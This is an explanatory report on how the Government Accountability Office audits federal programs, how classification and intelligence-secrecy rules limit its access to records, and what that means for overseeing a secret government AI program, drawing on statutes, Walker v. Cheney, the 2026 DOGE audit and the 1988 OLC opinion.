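# Congressional Auditors and Classified Programs: the Government Accountability Office, Technical Expertise and Secret AI Projects

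## What congressional auditors do and how secrecy restricts them

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the audit and investigation agency of the United States Congress. It is part of the legislative branch, outside the departments it examines, and its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term. Congress created the agency in the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921, which moved auditing from the Treasury to a body independent of the executive branch, according to GAO's *Government Accountability Office* (2014).

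Until the end of the Second World War, GAO's staff mainly checked vouchers and receipts to see whether spending was legal. Their work then expanded to the programs that the money paid for. According to GAO's *History*, the agency began to recruit scientists, actuaries and computer experts in 1974, when Congress expanded GAO's role in evaluating programs. In 2004 Congress changed the agency's name from the General Accounting Office to the Government Accountability Office. GAO now has a staff of about 3,200. It has had only an acting head since December 2025, as The Contrarian noted in late 2026.

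### From a request to a report

About 95 percent of this work starts in Congress, according to *How Does GAO Serve Congress?* (GAO, 2025). Roughly half of that comes from mandates, which are provisions in legislation that order a study, and the rest comes from requests by committee leaders. Nikki Clowers of GAO (2025) said in a podcast that more than 600 new requests and mandates arrive in a typical year, on top of about 150 mandates that recur every year or two.

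Under its 2017 *Congressional Protocols*, GAO gives first priority to mandates, then to requests from the leaders of either chamber and from committee chairs and ranking members, and last to requests from individual members. It gives the majority and the minority equal weight. The Comptroller General can also start an audit on his or her own authority, but GAO reserves only a limited part of its resources for such audits. Members can request an audit only of a program they know exists, and the executive branch tells very few of them about the most sensitive programs, a limit the protocols do not discuss.

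GAO generally accepts or declines a request within ten business days, and gives a reason if it declines. When staff are free, a team spends about three months designing the audit, according to GAO's *The Report Process*. The team's dealings with the agency under audit follow the *Agency Protocols*, which GAO (2019) published so that agencies would know what to expect. The team sends the agency a letter listing its questions, then meets agency officials at an "entrance conference", which GAO expects the agency to schedule within 14 days. At this meeting, the auditors explain which records and people they need and whether the work requires security clearances.

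After gathering evidence, GAO holds a second meeting to confirm the facts. It then sends the agency a draft, and the agency usually has 7 to 30 days to comment. If the agency disagrees with a finding, GAO prints the disagreement alongside its own position. GAO issues the final report about two weeks after the comments. The member of Congress who requested a report can delay its public release by up to 30 days, but GAO releases reports mandated by Congress immediately. Congress chooses the subject in nearly every case, but not the method or the conclusions.

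### Financial audits and program audits

A financial audit checks that money was spent and recorded as the law requires. GAO audits the accounts of the whole federal government every year to reach an "opinion", a formal verdict on whether the financial statements give a fair picture. It could not give one for fiscal year 2025, when the government's net costs were about $7.3 trillion. GAO's *Financial Audit* (2026) attributes this to serious financial management problems at the Department of Defense, along with poor accounting for transactions between federal agencies and weaknesses in how the government prepares the statements. GAO (2026) told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that the Defense Department has never had a clean opinion on its own accounts.

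A program audit, which GAO calls a performance audit, examines whether a program works, what it costs and how well its managers run it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) is an example. The law requires this assessment every year, and the 2026 edition covered 104 of the Defense Department's most expensive weapon programs. The auditors collected program documents, sent the program offices a questionnaire and interviewed officials. They found that the average time to deliver a capability had risen to more than 12 years. They also found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered a fast track meant to take five years did so with immature technologies between 2018 and 2025. GAO recommended that the department require such programs to start with mature technology or to develop the immature parts separately. The department agreed, and GAO lists the recommendation as open until it can confirm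 that the department has acted on it.

Neither kind of audit can replace the other, because a missile program's accounts can be accurate or badly kept whether or not the missile flies. Program audits also require more from both the auditor and the agency. To trace a payment, an auditor needs the contract, the invoice and the ledger. To decide whether a technology is ready, the auditor has to see and understand the test results, so the agency has to disclose details of the program itself as well as its finances.

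### What an audit adds to a hearing

Committees already question officials in public and behind closed doors, but these hearings produce testimony, most of it from senior people with prepared statements. Auditors can check that testimony against the three other kinds of evidence in GAO's protocols: documents, physical inspection and the auditors' own calculations.

Auditors read the records themselves. GAO typically asks for copies, and it claims access to drafts, internal memorandums and papers that officials wrote before a decision, which rarely come up at congressional hearings. Its auditors also expect to visit sites and interview the employees who do the work and the contractors who support them. An engineer who ran a test can describe it in more detail than an agency head who may have seen only one line about it in a summary. If officials dispute a finding in a way that matters to the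 report, they must provide any supporting documents along with their explanation so that the auditors can verify it.

In the weapons assessment, several major programs had postponed interim milestones or key decisions without changing their final delivery dates. An official who quoted one of those dates at a hearing would have stated the official schedule correctly but still given the committee the wrong idea. GAO compared this year's schedules with last year's and concluded that the dates were doubtful and that the 12-year average would probably rise.

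The last difference is that auditors follow up on their recommendations. The law gives an agency 180 days after a report to tell Congress and GAO what it has done, or plans to do, about each recommendation. GAO then collects documents and does enough checking of its own to verify that the agency has taken the actions it reported. It also keeps a public database of open recommendations, so a committee that returns to the subject two years later can find out which ones are still unresolved.

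None of this obliges an agency to act. In reports going back to 2022, GAO has recommended that the Defense Department rewrite its policies on buying, testing and engineering weapons. The department agreed with many of these recommendations but has not fully carried them out. Audits are also slow. Design takes three months and comments often take another month, so audits are poorly suited to a decision that Congress must make next week. They are most useful for supplying checked facts for hearings. GAO's staff testify about 60 times a year, and GAO also helps members prepare questions for other witnesses.

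### Clearances, compartments and need to know

Everything so far assumes that the auditors can get at the evidence. In a classified program they have to pass several separate barriers first.

The basic restriction is the information's classification level, which the agency where it originated decides. There are three levels. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), disclosing Confidential information would damage national security, disclosing Secret information would cause serious damage, and disclosing Top Secret information would cause "exceptionally grave" damage. A security clearance means that the government has investigated someone and considers him or her fit to see material up to a given level.

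A Top Secret clearance does not give an analyst access to all Top Secret information. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence material that requires approval for a specific compartment in addition to a clearance, and approval for one compartment does not give access to others. A special access program is a classified program with stricter access rules than its classification level alone requires. The Defense Department uses these programs for some of its most sensitive weapons and operations, and often keeps a list of the people who may know about them.

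The third barrier is need to know, a decision by the holder of classified information that a cleared person requires it for official work. This barrier is especially awkward for auditors because the holder is normally the agency under audit. A GAO analyst can have the right clearance and access to the right compartments and still be told by an official that the audit does not require a particular file. The official may be sincere, but an outsider can't easily tell ordinary caution about secrets from reluctance to face an audit.

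GAO holds that its legal right of access covers classified records like any others. It must protect those records as strictly as the agency that holds them does, and it commits to assigning the work only to staff with the necessary clearances. It also holds that it need not sign a nondisclosure agreement to see records the law entitles it to see. But this is one party's reading of the law. In *Intelligence Reform* (2008), its testimony to Congress, GAO acknowledged "historical challenges" to its ability to audit the intelligence community, the US agencies and offices that the law treats as intelligence bodies, including the CIA and parts of the Defense Department.

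Secrecy also limits who in Congress can learn about a program. Two select committees oversee intelligence, one in the Senate (created in 1976) and one in the House (created in 1977). Each chamber's Armed Services Committee oversees defense, and the defense subcommittee of its Appropriations Committee handles defense funding. These committees are the most likely to know that a secret program exists and to have staff who can read about it. Members who sit on none of them are much less likely to have either the knowledge or the staff. A House member may have no more than two cleared people in their personal office, and neither may hold a clearance with access to SCI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

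Agencies, rather than GAO, decide how GAO's reports are classified. GAO staff mark the whole draft at the level of the most sensitive information in it and send it to the agency for a security review, and the agency returns it with markings that show what is classified. If several agencies disagree, GAO applies the level chosen by the agency where the information originated. The finished report goes only to people with the right clearance and a need to know, and the public generally sees no more than an unclassified title. Classified recommendations stay out of the public database. The audited agency cannot use the security review to change a finding, but it has a large say in who can read it. Much of the pressure on officials to act on an ordinary audit comes from newspapers, outside experts and members of Congress who happen across the report, and most of that pressure is missing when the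 audit is classified.

### Five requirements for auditing a secret program

An audit of a secret program therefore requires five things, and it can fail for want of any one of them.

Auditing requires a right to records, meaning that the agency has a legal duty to give auditors what they ask for. Without that right, auditors see only what the agency volunteers, which is roughly what a hearing would have produced. Auditors also need a way to enforce the right. GAO can generally ask a federal court to order an agency to hand over a record, but this power is narrower than its right of access, so an agency can be legally required to provide a record even when no court will order it to.

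The third requirement is people with security clearances. The auditors need the right clearance level, access to the right compartments and an accepted need to know, and someone in Congress must be able to read their reports.

The fourth is technical skill. A cleared auditor who cannot tell a good test from a bad one can confirm little more than that a test took place. GAO's protocols limit the agency to work within its "authority and competency", so a lack of expertise can prevent an audit altogether.

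The fifth is independence, both of individual auditors and of the agency. According to GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards*, GAO asks its analysts and auditors to attest every two weeks that they are independent. This is meant to keep them off audits in which they have a personal interest. It doesn't protect the agency as a whole from pressure, for example through the choice of its head or through its budget.

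Many people meet some of these requirements. The engineers inside a secret program have the clearances and the skill, but they would be judging their own work. A university scientist may have the skill and independence but no right to see the program's documents. An inspector general, the watchdog inside a department, comes closer to meeting them all and can criticize the department openly. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in November 2026 that the department had failed its financial audit for the ninth year in a row, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). But an inspector general, unlike GAO, works within the executive branch.

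A secret government program to develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) would need all five at once. Very few people outside the program would have both the clearance to see the work and the expertise to judge it. Without auditors who could check the program, Congress would know only what the officials in charge chose to tell it.

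## The right to see records and the power to enforce it

GAO has had a legal right to see agency records since 1921, but it could not enforce that right in court until 1980, when *Public Law 96-226* allowed the Comptroller General to sue an agency that refuses. Both powers are now in Title 31 of the U.S. Code, which covers public money. Congress made exceptions to the power to sue that do not apply to the right to see records.

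### The five statutes

*Observations on GAO Access to Information on CIA Programs and Activities*, by GAO managing director Henry Hinton (2001), lists the provisions that matter for a secret program. Section 712, the broadest, requires the Comptroller General to investigate "all matters related to the receipt, disbursement, and use of public money". Section 3523 requires the Comptroller General to audit the financial transactions of every agency unless another law makes an exception. Under section 717, the Comptroller General must evaluate a program when either chamber orders it or a committee with jurisdiction asks, and may also do so on his or her own initiative. Section 3524 covers unvouchered spending, which officials account for only by certifying that they made it, without the usual supporting papers.

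These four provisions define GAO's work, and Section 716 gives it access to the records it needs. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, each agency "shall give" the Comptroller General the information he or she requires about the agency's "duties, powers, activities, organization, and financial transactions". That covers much more than the agency's accounts and is broad enough for a program audit.

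The wording also lets the Comptroller General judge what an audit requires, whereas the need-to-know rule leaves that judgment to the official who holds the record. Each side in a dispute over a classified file can therefore cite a rule. GAO staff who leak a record face the same statutory penalties as the agency's own employees.

### The steps to a lawsuit

Most requests are informal. An audit team asks for a record, and the agency provides it or negotiates. If the record doesn't arrive within "a reasonable time", which the statute does not define, the Comptroller General may send the head of the agency a demand letter, which must state GAO's authority to inspect the record and the reason for the inspection.

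The agency head then has 20 days to reply with a description of what the agency is withholding and why. If GAO still hasn't seen the record by then, the Comptroller General may send a formal report on the refusal to Congress, the President, the Attorney General, the agency head and the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, the White House budget office). After another 20 days, the Comptroller General may sue in the federal district court in Washington. The fastest route from demand letter to lawsuit therefore takes about 40 days.

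GAO chooses its own lawyer for the case. This matters because the Justice Department, which represents the government in most litigation, may be defending the agency. If GAO wins and the agency head disobeys the order, the court can hold the official in contempt.

The agency head has to answer the demand letter, but the Comptroller General can stop after the letter or after the report. Either can be enough to get an agency to resume negotiating.

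### When GAO cannot sue

Section 716 rules out a lawsuit in three situations, including when the record relates to activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and when another statute specifically exempts the record from disclosure to GAO. That statute must either leave the agency no discretion, set particular criteria for withholding or name particular types of record, so a general duty to keep secrets may not be enough. Congress can also specify in advance that a statute gives no exemption. The U.S. Code's *Access to Certain Information* does this for the Social Security Act, no part of which limits GAO's access.

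The third bar protects internal deliberations and law enforcement files. It applies only if the President or the OMB director certifies both that the government could withhold the record under the corresponding exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act and that disclosure could reasonably be expected to "impair substantially the operations of the Government". Neither official can delegate the certification. The certification and a complete explanation must reach GAO and Congress within 20 days after GAO files its report.

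The intelligence bar is much easier to use. The statute sets no deadline for the President's designation and doesn't require an explanation or a showing of harm. The definitions of "foreign intelligence" and "counterintelligence" limit the bar, but Hinton refers to Executive Order 12333 for those definitions, and a president can amend an executive order.

Classification alone does not bar GAO from suing for records. A weapon or research project can be Top Secret without being an intelligence activity, and in that case GAO could in principle sue. Much would depend on which agency ran the project and how the President chose to describe it.

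All three bars restrict what the Comptroller General may do in court. The agency's duty to provide the information is in a separate subsection that does not mention them. This wording supports Hinton's conclusion that the bars "do not restrict GAO's basic rights of access" but limit only its ability to compel access. The bars also don't cover the steps before a lawsuit, so GAO can still send a demand letter about a designated intelligence activity and report a refusal to Congress.

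Under GAO's reading of the law, an agency that refuses such a record is breaking the law, though GAO can't get a court to order its release. The executive branch has not accepted that reading for intelligence, and the Justice Department rejected it in a 1988 opinion. The dispute often makes little practical difference to the audit team, which goes without the record either way, but it matters more to Congress. A committee that accepts GAO's reading can treat a refusal as a breach of duty rather than a choice the agency was free to make, and can respond with a subpoena or through the agency's budget.

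### Unvouchered funds

Congress removed the right to see records for some secret spending. The duty in section 716 does not apply to unvouchered expenditures, which the U.S. Code covers separately in *Auditing expenditures approved without vouchers*.

Under those rules, GAO may audit such spending to determine whether the law authorized it and whether it actually took place. This financial audit does not cover what the money achieved. GAO may give the results only to the President or the agency head, but if they do not resolve a discrepancy it finds, GAO may also inform a short list of committees.

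The President can exempt transactions about sensitive foreign intelligence, counterintelligence or law enforcement investigations from audit if an audit would expose the details of an active investigation or endanger its sources. The exemption can cover whole categories of transactions. The CIA has a broader exception. Under a 1949 law, its director can certify spending of a "confidential, extraordinary, or emergency nature", and GAO has no access to those accounts, though the intelligence committees may review them.

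Hinton stressed that this account covers only part of the CIA's money and that, in GAO's view, it is the only specific exemption from GAO's right of access to the agency. The way a secret program is funded therefore affects what auditors may ask for. If the CIA ran a project out of its certified account, GAO would have no claim to the spending records. Section 716 would still cover a project the Defense Department paid for in the ordinary way, however highly classified.

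### Walker v. Cheney

GAO first used its power to sue in February 2002, 22 years after Congress granted it. It sued Vice President Dick Cheney, who had led a task force that President George W. Bush set up in January 2001 to develop a national energy policy. Two congressmen, each the ranking minority member of a House committee, had heard that the task force met privately with outsiders, including political contributors. They asked GAO to find out who had attended, how the task force chose whom to invite and what it all cost.

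Cheney's lawyers gave GAO some expense documents but disputed its authority to investigate. GAO said the documents did not show what the money was for. The Comptroller General, David Walker, sent a demand letter on July 18, 2001. He later dropped his request for minutes and notes, and filed his report on August 17. The White House could then have tried to block a lawsuit with a certification, but neither the President nor the OMB director made one. Walker waited some months after the September 11 attacks and then sued.

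The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* in 2002 because Walker lacked standing, the constitutional requirement that a plaintiff have suffered a concrete, personal injury. Walker had no personal stake in the records and was acting as an agent of Congress, so the judge asked whether Congress had been injured. He found its general interest in information for legislation and oversight too vague to count. The judge relied on *Raines v. Byrd*, in which the Supreme Court had refused to hear a suit by six members of Congress who complained that a new law reduced their power.

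The judge also gave weight to the fact that neither chamber had authorized the suit and no committee had subpoenaed the records. Four senators who chaired committees or subcommittees had written to urge Walker to continue, but not in their capacity as chairs. The judge did not accept the 1980 law as proof that the "current Congress" wanted this Comptroller General to pursue this dispute.

The judge never decided whether sections 712 and 717 covered the task force, so the question of GAO's statutory authority was still open when the case ended. Barbara Comstock (2002), who welcomed the decision for the Justice Department in *Statement of Barbara Comstock, Director of Public Affairs*, still wrote of a suit "without legal authority".

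GAO announced in February 2003 that it would not appeal. It maintained that the judge was wrong and that his decision applied only to the unusual facts of the case. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), in its 2004 report *Walker v. Cheney*, was less confident, finding nothing in the opinion that clearly limited it in this way. A later judge might well limit the ruling, because a suit against the Vice President raises harder constitutional questions than a suit against a department. If the reasoning extends to ordinary agencies, GAO's power to sue them is nearly useless.

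### The 2017 Act

Congress responded 14 years later with the GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017, which added a new opening paragraph to section 716. This paragraph authorizes the Comptroller General to obtain the agency records needed for audits, evaluations and investigations, "including through the bringing of civil actions". Courts hearing such cases must recognize the "continuing force and effect" of this authorization until Congress repeals it.

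The second provision plainly responds to the judge's remark about the current Congress. GAO no longer has to show that current members share the wishes of those who voted for the law, and a judge can no longer easily say that Congress left its position on lawsuits unclear.

The Act is much less certain to solve the problem of standing. Standing is a constitutional requirement, and a statute that authorizes a lawsuit does not by itself give Congress a concrete injury. A judge who followed *Walker* could accept the authorization and still ask what harm the missing records had done. The judge in *Walker* found that earlier decisions letting a chamber or committee enforce its own demand for information did not apply, because no chamber or committee had made such a demand. GAO would therefore probably have a better chance if a committee had formally demanded the same records first.

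The Act also left the three bars unchanged, so GAO has no more power to sue for records of a designated intelligence activity than it had in 1980.

### The DOGE audit of 2026

A recent audit shows how well GAO's right to see records works when secrecy is not the obstacle. In January 2025, an executive order established the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and put teams into federal agencies to modernize their technology and cut costs. The order required agency heads to give DOGE's central office full and prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems. Members of Congress were worried about the personal data in those systems and asked GAO to check how well six of the agencies had protected it.

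After 18 months of work, GAO reported in *DOGE* (September 29, 2026) that it could not answer the question. The table draws on GAO's summary and on FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026).

| Agency | What it gave GAO | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Levels of access to eight systems; proof that six team members had a privacy briefing and four finished security training | Proof that the rest of the team had finished the training |
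| Department of Education | Confirmation that two of six team members had access; security rules signed by five | The sixth signed copy; the level of access |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Evidence of a background check in progress and of another from 2017 | Whether the 2017 check had a favorable result |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Partial information on access to systems | Any information on security controls |
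| Department of Veterans Affairs | A statement that DOGE liaisons and contractors had standard access | The list of systems; the level of access; any information on controls |
| Small Business Administration | No information on access or controls | The list of systems; any information on controls |

The first four agencies reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems between them, but GAO could not determine whether team members could view or alter personal data. The consumer bureau and the securities commission told GAO that their DOGE teams had caused no security or privacy incidents. MeriTalk's *Agencies Failed to Provide Full Records on DOGE System Access* (2026) reports that GAO could not verify this because neither agency gave it access to the systems that track incidents and user activity.

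The consumer bureau, the securities commission and the Department of Education cited pending litigation or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding records. The consumer bureau also complained of an undue burden and called the review a "fishing expedition". Two of the six agencies denied that GAO had any authority to investigate, as David DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*.

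The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration objected that GAO cannot audit at the request of a committee's ranking member. The requesters were ranking members of several committees and five other Democrats, and section 717 mentions requests from committees, not individual members. But the same section allows the Comptroller General to evaluate a program on his or her own initiative, and nothing in it prevents a ranking member from suggesting one. An agency's duty to provide information under section 716 also does not depend on who asked for the audit. If the objection succeeded, the majority party, which controls the committees, could decide which audits the minority was allowed to have.

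GAO replied that it has "ample statutory authority" for the work and that the agencies' reasons do not diminish its right to the information. It said it had routinely obtained such material in earlier cybersecurity audits, some of it from the same agencies.

GAO's audit of the Treasury is evidence that such work is possible. In April 2026 GAO reported that a DOGE team had broad access to three federal payment systems, and that one employee had sent payment information to another agency's team without encrypting it or getting approval. GAO could make six specific recommendations because it had seen enough to know what had gone wrong.

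GAO's trouble getting records extended beyond these six agencies. MeriTalk's *GAO Says Missing Records Obscure DOGE Ethics, Disclosure Compliance* (2026) reports that in August 2026 GAO could not determine whether DOGE staff had taken ethics training or filed financial disclosures, because the Executive Office of the President and 10 of 25 agencies had not supplied everything it asked for in time.

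None of the objections to the September audit, including pending litigation and undue burden, is a bar under section 716. The statute gave GAO a right to the records and a way to enforce it in court, but FedScoop's account of the audit mentions no lawsuit.

### Why GAO seldom sues

The power to sue has often helped GAO get records without a lawsuit. CRS describes a dispute from 2000, when a House committee wanted to know how the executive branch approved United Nations peacekeeping operations. GAO sent demand letters to the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council, which had not produced the records. The State Department refused the demand but negotiated "reasonable access". The Defense Department agreed to give access only after GAO filed its report, the last step before a lawsuit. The National Security Council refused, and the OMB director certified that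 disclosure would harm the government's operations, which ended the matter.

This works only as long as agencies think that GAO might sue and win. Another defeat, this time against an ordinary department, could confirm the broad reading of *Walker* and weaken GAO in every later negotiation, which is a good reason to hold back from suing. In 2002, Walker himself thought that not suing was the greater risk. FindLaw quotes him as warning that if GAO let Cheney's refusal pass, a "pattern of records access denials" could follow. The DOGE audits look like what he feared, though it isn't clear from them whether agencies refused because they no longer expected a lawsuit.

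Lawsuits are also slow. The district court took almost ten months to dismiss *Walker*, and GAO expected an appeal to take several years and a lot of money. A House committee that wants facts for a bill has at most two years before the next election. In the DOGE case, the temporary organization expired on July 4, 2026, almost three months before GAO's report came out, and a lawsuit might have taken even longer. GAO must also keep auditing the agencies it would be suing, and it usually gets more from them by negotiating.

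Ranking members can ask GAO for an audit, but they normally can't issue a committee subpoena without the majority's cooperation. A suit over the DOGE records would have begun much as *Walker* did, with requests from the minority and no formal demand from a chamber or committee. The 2017 Act would have helped GAO, but the judge could still have asked how Congress as a body had been harmed. A majority from the president's party has little reason to strengthen such a case, so GAO is likely to be weakest in court when the same party holds Congress and the White House.

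GAO instead published the refusals, agency by agency. Reporters covered them the same day, and any member of Congress can now use the report at a hearing. If a program is secret, however, the account of what the agency withheld may also be classified, and only the few members and staff with access to it could take up the matter.

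## Whether intelligence oversight belongs to the intelligence committees alone

Section 716 bars GAO from suing for certain intelligence records. Since 1988 the executive branch has made the broader claim that GAO has no right to intelligence records at all, because Congress gave oversight of intelligence only to its two intelligence committees.

The claim comes from the Office of Legal Counsel's *Investigative Authority of the General Accounting Office* (1988). The office advises the executive branch on the law, and agencies normally treat its opinions as binding. In June 1988 GAO told the National Security Council that it was starting a case study of Manuel Noriega, the leader of Panama. It wanted to know how US agencies had gathered information about him and what part it had played in policy. Its staff were interested in intelligence files, law enforcement files and the executive branch's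 internal deliberations. The council asked whether it had to cooperate, and on August 16 Douglas Kmiec, the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, replied that it did not.

The Noriega request was a poor test case for GAO, which was asking for some of the most sensitive records the government holds in order to judge decisions that presidents regard as their own. Even a congressional official who thought the OLC opinion "simply wrong" called the request misguided, according to Secrecy News' *GAO Access to Intel Obstructed by 1988 OLC Opinion* (2010).

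### Foreign policy as the President's own business

Kmiec first argued, on grounds unrelated to secrecy, that GAO had no program to evaluate. In his view, GAO's other audit provisions cover only finances, so an inquiry that goes beyond money must rest on section 717, which lets GAO evaluate "a program or activity the Government carries out under existing law". Kmiec argued that Congress meant statutes by "existing law", because "existing" suggests something that may lapse, as statutes do and the President's constitutional powers generally do not. A 1970 House report also described the provision's purpose as helping Congress judge whether its own programs were meeting their goals. GAO had asked about policy toward Panama without naming any statute, and the Constitution gives the President the conduct of diplomacy.

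Kmiec's argument is narrower than it seems. He accepted that Congress has passed laws on foreign aid and arms sales, and that a request about those would raise "reasonable and legitimate questions" about what GAO could see. He left GAO free to reframe its request. On his reading, GAO could still evaluate a program that Congress sets up by statute, even one with a diplomatic or military purpose, but not a President's decision about how to treat a foreign leader.

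GAO reads its powers more broadly. Hinton cited section 712, on the use of public money, as authority to review programs as well as accounts. Most of the intelligence community would also pass Kmiec's own test. The CIA exists under the National Security Act of 1947, and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who heads the intelligence community, exists under a 2004 act that GAO says left its audit authority unchanged. Their hiring, buying and planning are therefore activities under existing law. Kmiec suggested in a footnote that gathering intelligence is a form of diplomacy and so belongs to the President, but that would not cover the management of an agency's workforce or contracts.

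### The Intelligence Oversight Act

The claim that intelligence oversight belongs to the intelligence committees alone rests on the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980. The Act requires the President and the heads of agencies involved in intelligence to keep the two intelligence committees informed, and in some circumstances the leaders of each chamber. Kmiec reasoned that Congress had made this the only way it would receive confidential intelligence, and he wrote that the Act "extinguishes" any access GAO might have had before.

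He relied on what people said about the Act at the time and quoted no words of the Act itself to that effect. President Jimmy Carter called it a "comprehensive system" of oversight when he signed it. Senator Jacob Javits welcomed the end of an arrangement that let about seven committees contend with the executive branch over intelligence. According to the Senate's report on the bill, the bill would cut the number of committees receiving reports on covert action from seven to two.

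These statements are good evidence that Congress wanted fewer committees to receive secrets routinely, but much weaker evidence that it wanted to stop anyone else from asking for them. An oversight system can cover every intelligence agency without excluding other overseers, and none of the people Kmiec quoted mentioned GAO.

In a letter to Congress of March 18, 2010, which Secrecy News (2010) obtained, GAO's acting head, Gene Dodaro, rejected the view that Congress had "implicitly exempted" intelligence from GAO's audits by creating a "special relationship" between the intelligence committees and the agencies. He did not want to displace that relationship. Congress had already written specific exceptions to GAO's powers over intelligence, the latest in 1980. On Kmiec's reading, Congress then removed GAO's access to all intelligence information a few months later without saying so. Courts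 are generally reluctant to find that one statute has silently repealed part of another.

The legislative history also contains evidence that Kmiec left out. Frederick Kaiser's *Government-wide Intelligence Community Management Reforms* (2008) quotes the resolution that created the Senate committee in 1976. The resolution preserves "the authority of any other committee to study and review any intelligence activity" that directly affects a matter within that committee's jurisdiction. The House committee's charter contains the same clause. Kaiser, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, concluded that the two committees have exclusive control of legislation on the CIA and the DNI but not exclusive oversight of any intelligence agency. If other committees may review intelligence activities, it is hard to see why GAO, which works for committees, may not do so on their behalf.

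Javits is difficult to cite in support of exclusivity, because in April 1980 he and Senator Frank Church, the leaders of the Foreign Relations Committee, asked for a clause to protect other committees. The Act accordingly requires the intelligence committees to alert the other committees promptly to any intelligence matter that needs their attention. Senator Daniel Akaka (2006) placed a memorandum recounting this history in the Congressional Record, in *Statement on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*. The history doesn't settle the dispute, because the clause lets the intelligence committees decide what to pass on, which fits the idea of a single channel.

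Kmiec's opinion also states its conclusion in two ways. The summary at the top describes the Act as "precluding" GAO from access, but the analysis ends by finding only that the administration may decline to grant access. Secrecy News asked how the Defense Department could have a standing instruction to share intelligence information with GAO if the law forbade it. That is a good objection to the summary, but not to the milder conclusion, which leaves agencies free to share the information if they choose.

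### Executive privilege

Kmiec offered only general guidance on executive privilege, the President's constitutional power to keep certain information confidential, because he had already found two grounds for refusal and GAO had not yet asked for particular documents. He considered the privilege strongest for national security secrets. It also protects open law enforcement files, whose release could help a suspect, and internal advice, because officials who expect publicity will be less frank. A committee that wants privileged material must show that the material is "demonstrably critical" to its work. The federal appeals court in Washington set that test in 1974, when it refused to order President Richard Nixon to give his tapes to the Senate's Watergate committee.

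Kmiec acknowledged that the privilege has limits. The executive branch must try to meet a legitimate request from Congress as far as it can without harm, for example by supplying a summary. Under a 1982 memorandum from President Ronald Reagan, only the President could authorize a claim of privilege against Congress, and only in compelling cases.

These limits give GAO little protection. Kmiec noted that the President does not have to claim the privilege formally until a committee issues a subpoena, so an official can refuse an auditor long before the President has to take responsibility for the refusal.

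Executive privilege doesn't support limiting oversight to the intelligence committees, because it protects particular information no matter who in Congress asks for it, and a President could assert it against those committees too. It also can't easily justify keeping GAO away from a whole agency. Section 716 separately restricts GAO's access to deliberative papers, and Congress would have had no reason to write that restriction if GAO had no claim to them.

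### The CIA's version of 1994

The CIA adopted the same position and extended it. In July 1994 Stanley Moskowitz, a CIA official, wrote an internal memorandum for the Director of Central Intelligence, who then ran the CIA and coordinated the other intelligence agencies. Under the policy it described, the CIA would brief GAO on its conclusions about the world, such as the threat from a foreign weapon, but would not answer questions about its own programs, sources or methods, which Moskowitz called "oversight" information (CIA 1994). He urged the director to confirm this policy and apply it to documents he controlled at other agencies, because GAO had begun several reviews of defense intelligence. Moskowitz wrote that oversight belonged to the intelligence committees, "not the GAO".

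Moskowitz added two arguments to Kmiec's. He cited the director's legal duty to protect intelligence sources and methods. Hinton answered that the law forbids only *unauthorized* disclosure, and that section 716 authorizes disclosure to GAO. Moskowitz also treated the bar on lawsuits over designated intelligence activities as an exemption from audit, and claimed that everything the CIA does falls under it "by definition". GAO rejects that reading of the bar, and the statute refers to activities that the President designates, wording that does not easily describe an entire agency.

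The memorandum also weakens the claim that oversight belongs to the intelligence committees alone. Moskowitz promised that the agencies would keep answering requests from the intelligence, armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, and only two of these six are intelligence committees. His objection was to auditors acting for the committees. He conceded that the committees might lack the resources to conduct audits themselves and might see GAO as "the easy way out".

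GAO has responded to the CIA mainly by seeking narrower access. Hinton argued in 2001 that GAO's authority at least covers the management and administrative functions that the CIA shares with every other agency. In 2008 GAO listed examples of these functions, including personnel, purchasing, information technology and financial management. GAO could review how long the CIA takes to hire analysts, for instance, without revealing whom those analysts study.

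The distinction is sound, but the two sides would have to agree on where to draw the line. At the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing on Akaka's bill, published as *Government-wide Intelligence Community Management Reforms* (2008), Walker, then Comptroller General, admitted that there is sometimes a gray area. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, told the same hearing how far the CIA could stretch the phrase "sources and methods". He had a declassified document that gave the agency's 1963 budget as $500 million, but when he asked for the 1964 figure, the CIA refused, saying it had to protect sources and methods.

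Agencies have since used the 1988 opinion against requests for ordinary management information. In 2006 the DNI's office declined to comment on a GAO report about how agencies share information on terrorism, saying the subject was outside GAO's purview. POGO's *The Director of National Intelligence is "beyond the GAO's purview"* recounts that GAO disagreed and complained that neither the DNI's office nor the Justice Department had supplied any legal analysis. By 2010 the FBI was citing the opinion to refuse a review of its counterterrorism staff. Dodaro protested that GAO had long examined such matters, including job vacancies. An adversary might learn something from a list of vacant posts, but such a list has little in common with the files GAO wanted on Noriega.

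### The practical case for a single channel

Even if the executive branch is wrong about the law, it may be right that using one channel is wiser. Each additional person who knows a secret adds to the risk that it will get out. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued in the 1980 debate that the more important the matter, the fewer people should know about it. An audit brings in a team, its supervisors, its lawyers and the staff who requested it. A leak that exposes an informant may get that person killed, and better management of the agency can't make up for that.

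The second consideration is trust. Intelligence officials have strong reasons to tell a committee as little as the law allows, and they say more when they deal with the same few people for years and find them discreet. The Senate's 1980 report described a relationship of "comity and mutual understanding, without confrontation". GAO normally publishes its work, and the member who requests an audit may be hostile to the agency. If officials expect auditors to question them about what they tell the committees in frank briefings, the committees could learn less than they do now.

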